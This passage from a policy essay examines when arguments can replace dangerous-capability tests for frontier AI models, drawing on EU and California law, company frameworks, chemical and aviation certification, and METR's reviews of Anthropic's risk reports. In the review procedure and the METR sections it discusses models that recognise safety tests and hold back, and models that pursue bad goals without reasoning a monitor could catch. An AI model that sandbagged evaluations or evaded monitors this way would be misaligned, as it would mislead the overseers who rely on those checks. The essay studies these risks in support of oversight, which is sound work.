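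Anthropic's current policy relies less on fixed triggers, such as its earlier fourfold rule, and more on Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, given their safeguards and how people use them. This lets Anthropic use evidence that a capability test would miss. But it makes errors harder to find, because a strong claim about safeguards can make up for a weak one about capability. METR would probably not have accepted the conclusion of one such report without its own evidence.

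Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI has added safeguards on the basis of inconclusive evidence, as it did with Astra. It has also accepted an argument in place of expensive work, as when it decided that gpt-oss was too far below the threshold for AI self-improvement to need worst-case training in that field.

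Google DeepMind uses regular evaluations to detect when a model is approaching a critical capability level. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches such a level can be released externally only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. Because the model has already reached the level, the safety case has to show that the safeguards are good enough rather than that the capability is absent. Google DeepMind's published safety case on scheming instead argued that the model lacked an ability.

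| Regime | Must a test be run? | What argument can do | Who decides | If the argument is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, classification | No | Rebut the presumption based on compute | The Commission | The Commission can designate the model later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Yes | Guide and interpret the tests, and justify lighter ones during development | The developer first, then the Commission | Restrictions, withdrawal, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
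| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework requires it | Whatever the framework allows | The developer | Up to $1 million for a violation, but not for a reasonable mistake made in good faith |
| Anthropic | Yes, in practice | Support an overall judgement of risk | Anthropic's executives | Anthropic revises its assessment and safeguards |
| OpenAI | Yes | Justify precautions, or show that a model is far below a threshold | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal group | OpenAI adds safeguards or holds back the model |
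| Google DeepMind | Yes | Show that safeguards are adequate for a capability the model has reached | An internal governance body | Google DeepMind revises its safety case and safeguards |

The biggest difference between law and company policy is in the last column. Under a company framework alone, the people who accepted a bad argument also decide what to do about it. They may respond well, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach, but nobody outside the company can require them to.

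### Proportionate assessment or an invitation to evade

One argument for lighter assessment is that fully assessing every small update would occupy evaluators who could be testing a more dangerous model. A light test may be enough for a model far below the threshold. Likewise, if the Commission's 36 evaluators had to examine a full file for every update, they would have little time for the few models near the frontier. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that has urged early enforcement, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models.

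The argument against this approach is that developers decide when the lighter treatment applies. They choose the trigger points, define the risk tiers, select the benchmarks and estimate the margin for error. A developer can make a lenient choice at each step without making one that is clearly wrong. In an open letter in November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like compute and evaluation results.

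Competition makes generous choices more tempting. Virkkunen has warned of a clear danger that companies under pressure will release products they haven't tested enough. Developers might reply that a serious incident would hurt them more than a delay, and that they have held models back at their own expense, as both companies that received the AI Office's questions have done. But a developer that is careful when a danger is obvious may still be optimistic when the evidence is unclear, which is when most argued claims are made.

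Penalties could discourage this, depending on their size and on how often regulators check. Suppose a developer can save €20 million by arguing that it doesn't need certain safeguards. If its turnover is €20 billion, the maximum EU fine is €600 million, and a chance of just over 3.3% of paying it outweighs the saving. If its turnover is €400 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is less than the saving, so even if the Commission were certain to find out, the threat of losing access to the market would have to deter it. In California, the $1 million penalty for a single violation is less than the $2 million test in the earlier cost calculation, although a developer might face several penalties as well as bad publicity.

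These figures support lighter assessment for large developers if the Commission tests some of their claims without warning. A few tests are enough, because a 5% chance of an evaluation that would expose a bad argument and lead to the maximum fine costs the larger developer €30 million on average, more than it saves. If the Commission never runs such an evaluation, or developers expect only a small fine, the same rules reward whichever company argues most confidently.

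## Checking an argument before accepting it

To tell a sound argument from a merely confident one, a regulator can learn from industries where companies have been asking to skip tests for decades. EU chemicals law and US aviation law both specify when analysis may replace a test.

### Replacing a chemical test

Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must supply data on the substance's hazards. Larger quantities require more tests, many of them on animals. Annex XI of the law lets companies replace some of these tests.

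A company can use a computer model that predicts a substance's effects from its chemical structure. reachonline.eu's *Annex XI*, an unofficial copy of the rules, lists four conditions:

- the model's "scientific validity has been established"
- the substance "falls within the applicability domain" of the model, which is the range of substances it can handle reliably
- the results are adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risks
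- the company documents the method adequately and reliably.

A company can also infer a substance's properties from similar substances, a method called read-across. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021) contains the current conditions. The company must be able to predict the properties "by interpolation to other substances in the group", so the new substance should lie between known ones. The evidence must cover the main things the missing study would have measured. If duration matters, the exposure period must be comparable or longer. The company must also summarise each study it relies on and explain "why the properties of the registered substance may be predicted" from those of the other substances.

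Several independent sources can also provide enough evidence together when none would alone. The company's justification then "must have regard to the information that would otherwise be obtained" from the missing study.

The rules are stricter when a test finds no danger. If a laboratory test on cells finds no hazard, the company must normally run the standard test as well, "to confirm the negative result", unless a validation study has established the cell method. A company can skip a 90-day toxicity study if a reliable 28-day study already shows severe effects and an "appropriate uncertainty factor" allows for the difference in length, but a 28-day study that finds no effects isn't enough by itself.

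These conditions work only if someone checks them. Three campaign groups, HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust (2025), complain that many companies' files break the rules, often because of the arguments they use in place of tests. Britain's version of the law is similar, and HSE's *General rules for adaptation given in UK REACH Annex 11* stresses that each replacement needs a justification specific to the information it replaces. A company therefore can't use one general argument to avoid several tests.

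### Replacing an aircraft test

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a large passenger aircraft, the manufacturer has to show that its structure is strong enough. Under section 25.307 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the manufacturer may use structural analysis only for the kinds of structure on which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". The section now also requires "substantiating tests" for any other structure.

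The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), which isn't binding, explains how much testing different structures need:

- For a new kind of structure, the manufacturer normally tests major parts or a nearly complete airframe.
- For a new structure that resembles a tested one, it can use the earlier results but may need some further tests.
- For a nearly identical structure, the earlier tests may be enough if the changes are minor and the manufacturer understands their effects. An example is a heavier aircraft with thicker parts and larger fasteners but the same materials and layout.

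The manufacturer has to justify its choice of category, including how far it is extrapolating beyond the stresses in earlier tests. The FAA trusts computer models of complex aircraft structures only when full-scale tests have validated them. If a test result differs from the analysis, the manufacturer should find out why, even if the part didn't break. AI developers could adopt the same rule. If a model scores 20 points above a forecast but stays below the danger threshold, the decision may not change, but the developer should trust the next forecast by the same method less.

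The FAA also requires manufacturers to show that everyone can leave an aircraft with more than 44 seats within 90 seconds. Under section 25.803 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), they must demonstrate this with real people unless the FAA finds that analysis and testing together will provide "data equivalent to that which would be obtained by actual demonstration". The FAA has good reason to allow this exception, because people can get hurt in evacuation trials.

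According to the FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012), manufacturers could at first use analysis for changes of up to 5% in passenger capacity. In 1978, the FAA removed that limit but required test data to support the analysis.

The analysis itself is simple. The time to evacuate *n* people through one exit is

*T* = preparation time + (*n* − 1) × average time per person

In the FAA's example, one door of a Boeing 757-200 took 10.0 seconds to prepare, and one person then left every 1.154 seconds. If a new layout sends 65 people to an equivalent door, the last person should be out after 10.0 + 64 × 1.154 = 83.9 seconds. With 75 people, that time rises to 95.4 seconds, and the layout fails.

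The FAA wants the analysis to be "a conservative prediction" of what a real trial would show. The manufacturer has to identify its data sources and let the FAA examine them. If it leaves out any of its own certification data that seem relevant, it should explain why, which makes it harder to use only the best trials.

An analysis can't correct a fault in the trials behind it. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* warns that any shortcomings in the existing requirements will carry over to future aircraft in this way. A forecast of AI capability has the same problem if researchers fit it to scores from tests that didn't properly elicit the models' capabilities.

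### Which conditions AI arguments can meet

Under both laws, an argument has to supply the information that the missing test would have supplied. Four other conditions appear in both, in different words:

| Condition | Chemicals | Aircraft | AI arguments now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests have validated the method | Established scientific validity | Experience of the method's reliability | Met by some forecasts of benchmark scores, but rarely by expert surveys or risk models |
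| The new case is within the validated range | Applicability domain, interpolation | A structure like those already tested | Plausible for small updates, not for a model that advances the frontier |
| There is a margin for error | Uncertainty factors | Conservative assumptions | Often promised, seldom given as a number |
| Other people can check the evidence | Study summaries and an explanation | Data sources open to the FAA | Met when an outside reviewer sees the unpublished evidence |

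Observational scaling comes closest to meeting the first condition, because its formulas accurately predicted the scores of models released later. Those results validate the method for predicting benchmark scores, but not for predicting real attacks.

The range is the hardest condition to meet at the frontier. A model more capable than any before it lies beyond the existing data, so REACH's standard of interpolation would exclude most arguments about it. AISI's trend in cyber capabilities looked stable until two models substantially exceeded it. An argument about a small update, or about a model well behind the frontier, is more likely to meet this condition.

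AI also raises two problems that chemicals and aircraft don't. A model may recognise a test and hold back, and users may later find prompts that make it more dangerous. A reviewer therefore needs evidence that the model was trying during testing, and an estimate of how much more capable users might make it.

### A review procedure

A reviewer can check for these conditions in five steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that someone could prove it wrong. It should specify the version of the model, the users, their tools and budget, the period, and the highest acceptable success rate.
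2. List every premise, including those the developer didn't mention, and mark which ones are measurements.
3. Look for the strongest counterexample to each premise. This can be a past case or a realistic situation in which the premise would be false.
4. Test the weakest premise, or ask the developer to.
5. Set a date on which the acceptance expires, and name the events that would reopen the case sooner.

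Suppose a developer wants to release a model, Q, through its own servers. Normally the developer would first have to test Q in a long simulated attack on a small company's network. It asks to skip this test because Q failed all 300 attempts at exercises in gaining administrator rights, a step the developer says every attacker must take.

The developer claims that "Q can't carry out a serious cyberattack". The reviewer can't test this, because "serious" could mean almost anything. They agree on a narrower claim: until 1 June, a person with basic technical skills and $10,000 who has got past Q's refusals will succeed in fewer than 5% of attempts to take over a network like the simulated one.

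The reviewer finds six premises and a counterexample to each:

| Premise | Strongest counterexample |
|---|---|
| The attacker needs Q to gain administrator rights | The attacker buys a stolen administrator password |
| The exercises resemble that step in the simulated network | The network runs older software with easier flaws |
| The 300 failures were genuine | A broken tool spoiled every attempt |
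| An attacker couldn't get more out of Q than the testers did | The attacker runs several copies of Q that check one another's work |
| Q was trying | Q recognised the exercises as a safety test and held back |
| Q won't become more capable before 1 June | The developer gives Q a new tool in April |

Only the failures were measured. The premise about administrator rights is the weakest, since an attacker with $10,000 may well be able to buy a password.

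To test it, the reviewer asks the developer to start Q inside the simulated network with an administrator password and the best available scaffold. These runs are much shorter than the full simulation because Q can skip the early steps. Q fails all 60 runs, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 4.9% on its success rate.

The result covers attackers who buy a password, and attackers who don't should find the task at least as hard. Any route that doesn't need administrator rights was also open to Q in these runs. The developer can therefore drop the premises about administrator rights and the exercises. The argument still depends on the other four premises, but so would the full simulation. The reviewer can accept the short test in place of the full simulation under the FAA's standard of equivalent data.

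The reviewer still has to consider repeated attempts. If Q's true success rate is 4.9%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The reviewer therefore accepts the claim for single attempts only and requires the developer to detect and block accounts used for repeated attempts.

The acceptance expires on 1 June. The case reopens earlier if:

- the developer retrains Q, gives it new tools or lets it run for longer
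- someone publishes a scaffold that clearly improves Q's results on similar tasks
- anyone uses Q to take over a real network
- the developer finds a fault in the tests or in the system that blocks repeated attempts.

Developers can take months to find such faults. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic revised an earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a classifier gap that had lasted 11 months. An expiry date would have given someone a reason to check whether the classifiers were running, though it wouldn't have revealed the gap by itself.

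### How doubt accumulates

Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure of each of the six premises, and the premises are independent. The chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or 74%. To be 95% sure that all six are true, the reviewer would have to be about 99.15% sure of each.

In practice, premises are seldom independent. If each of six premises has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 95% if one mistake would make them all false at once, but 70% if no two are ever false together. A reviewer who doesn't know how the premises are related can claim only that the chance is at least 70%.

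If a premise is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the model has a 30% chance of having the capability if the argument is unsound. With six independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the overall chance is 7.9%. A developer could skip both a good test and the safeguards in the earlier cost calculation if that chance were below 0.26%, but the reviewer would then have to be about 99.85% sure of each premise. Hardly anyone could defend that figure for a premise such as "Q was trying".

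Removing premises from an argument makes it stronger, even if confidence in the remaining premises stays the same. In the invented case, the short test reduced the six premises to four, which raises the chance that all of them are true from 74% to 81%. On the same assumptions, the chance of danger falls to 5.6%. That is still above the 2% at which safeguards were worthwhile when no test was available, so the reviewer can waive the long simulation but not the safeguards.

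A second argument for the same conclusion helps more if it shares no premises with the first. If two independent arguments each have a 74% chance of being sound, there is a 93% chance that at least one is. If both depend on the premise that the model was trying, that chance falls to 90%. Reviewers should therefore check for shared premises before treating arguments as independent.

All these calculations depend on someone's estimates for the premises. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify their confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but trying showed them ways to improve the safety case. They suggest having several language models estimate how likely each basic claim is to be true, compare their reasons and revise their answers, as human experts do in the Delphi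 method. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate, since the models may make the same mistakes. They also suggest using the estimates to decide which possible flaws to investigate first, which seems more useful because it requires only a rough ranking.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For each major claim, it separately rates whether Anthropic provided enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with the claim. This lets METR accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, which it has done more than once.

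METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from its tests, and answered questions in writing and in interviews with key employees. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the assessment would depend on, and asked whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower.

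One of Anthropic's premises was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but noted that a model might act on a bad goal almost instinctively, without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to catch. Anthropic had also cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks, but METR thought the two were barely related.

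An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final issues were new, so more than 11 of the original ones were gone. METR agreed that the risk was very low, and wanted Anthropic to say more clearly which evidence would change the conclusion if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. For the review, Anthropic showed METR five passages that it had removed from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's two major objections were that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do.

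The private information strengthened some parts of Anthropic's case and weakened others. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be very unlikely to have dangerous goals. After learning more about the differences in training and scale, METR concluded that Opus 4.5's behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer model. Anthropic also told METR that its automated scan for bad incentives had failed on 4% of the training environments, but a basic manual check found nothing worse in those. METR also learned that faults in one sabotage test had probably made the model look too capable. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

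Anthropic's argument about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) published an original review of the argument and an updated version, which assumes that Anthropic will correct its description of the survey. The correction removes an inaccurate statement but adds no new evidence, so METR's objections to the reasoning remain. For example, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields without arguing for this premise. METR thought the premise was probably right but wanted Anthropic to show that AI research would be automated first.

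Anthropic shared the supporting evidence on 6 March, and METR sent its two finished versions on 27 April, well after the model's release. A review that late can improve the next report but can't inform the release it covers. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It neither did so nor made redactions, but readers can't learn much from a reviewer's silence if the developer may have caused it. METR wants to limit this power to redactions in future.

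METR wrote the risk assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) itself, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When an outside organisation chooses the premises, the developer has less chance to leave out an awkward one. METR still depends on the companies for information.

A developer can also choose not to have a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for an outside review of its risk reports. The Trust hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and he thought it should at least request one for the next report.

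### How much access a reviewer needs

Most outside evaluators get less access than METR had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They distinguish three levels of access to a model and match each to a suitable use:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Suitable use |
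|---|---|---|
| Black-box, with minimal information | Send questions and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minor updates and models with low risk |
| Grey-box, with substantial information | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of different words | Models with a significant jump in capability |
| White-box, with comprehensive information | Inspect the whole model and fine-tune it | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the evaluation |

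When an argument replaces a test, information can matter more than access to the model. To check an argument based on filtered training data, a reviewer needs to know what the filter removed, which questioning the model can't establish. To check an argument that a model can't do something, the reviewer also needs to fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access increases the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time, but they think secure systems, legal agreements and limits on who sees what can deal with most of these problems.

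### Whether companies act on the findings

A review improves safety only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) searched 449 evaluation reports published by governments, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 were test results that pointed to a credible danger in an identifiable model or developer. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk.

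The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. A response counted only if it was something like a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company said that the finding had prompted it. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The study measures only what outsiders can verify, so companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings. A company may fix a problem quietly, or fix it before publication without giving credit, as Anthropic might have done with some of METR's objections if METR hadn't published its counts. But a regulator is also an outsider, and it can't rely on a review to correct a bad argument if it can't find out what the developer did in response. It can require the developer to answer each significant finding in writing, with a date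 for any fix, and have the reviewer confirm that the fix works.

### The case against safety cases

The UK's Nimrod aircraft had both a written safety case and an independent adviser. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot air duct. All 14 people on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed that the Nimrod aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The independent adviser approved the work without checking it properly.

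Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A safety case encourages it, because the people writing it start with the conclusion that the system is safe and then have to find support for it. AI developers are also under pressure to release their products. A year of use without a disaster can seem as reassuring as the Nimrod aircraft's 30 years of flying, although the next model may be able to do things the last one couldn't.

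*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports a related objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that an evaluation based on safety cases has to confirm only one convincing argument, after which testing can stop.

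Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety engineering and law, reply that these objections apply to badly made safety cases. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. The main work is collecting evidence about risks, and the evaluation of military equipment continues after it enters service. They call a case that serves only to approve a decision "paper safety", a failure that their field has long recognised.

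But Feakins and colleagues think many AI safety cases are at risk of the same failure. They say AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made good decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. AI developers too often argue that a finished model is safe because nobody could find a problem with it. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues for supporting its claim about novel attacks with evidence without arguing why that evidence is enough.

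The comparison with engines is fair but limited, because an engineer decides how strong a turbine blade will be, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Developers can still record the decisions that affect dangerous abilities, such as which documents they removed from the training data and whether they trained the model in a way that might teach it to hide its reasoning. Reviewers can use these records to check premises that a test of the finished model can't settle.

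To counter confirmation bias, Clymer and colleagues recommend that someone also write a risk case, which uses the evidence to argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that using both kinds of case would fail. A risk case would take little work compared with a full evaluation, and its author would have a reason to examine premises that everyone else takes for granted.
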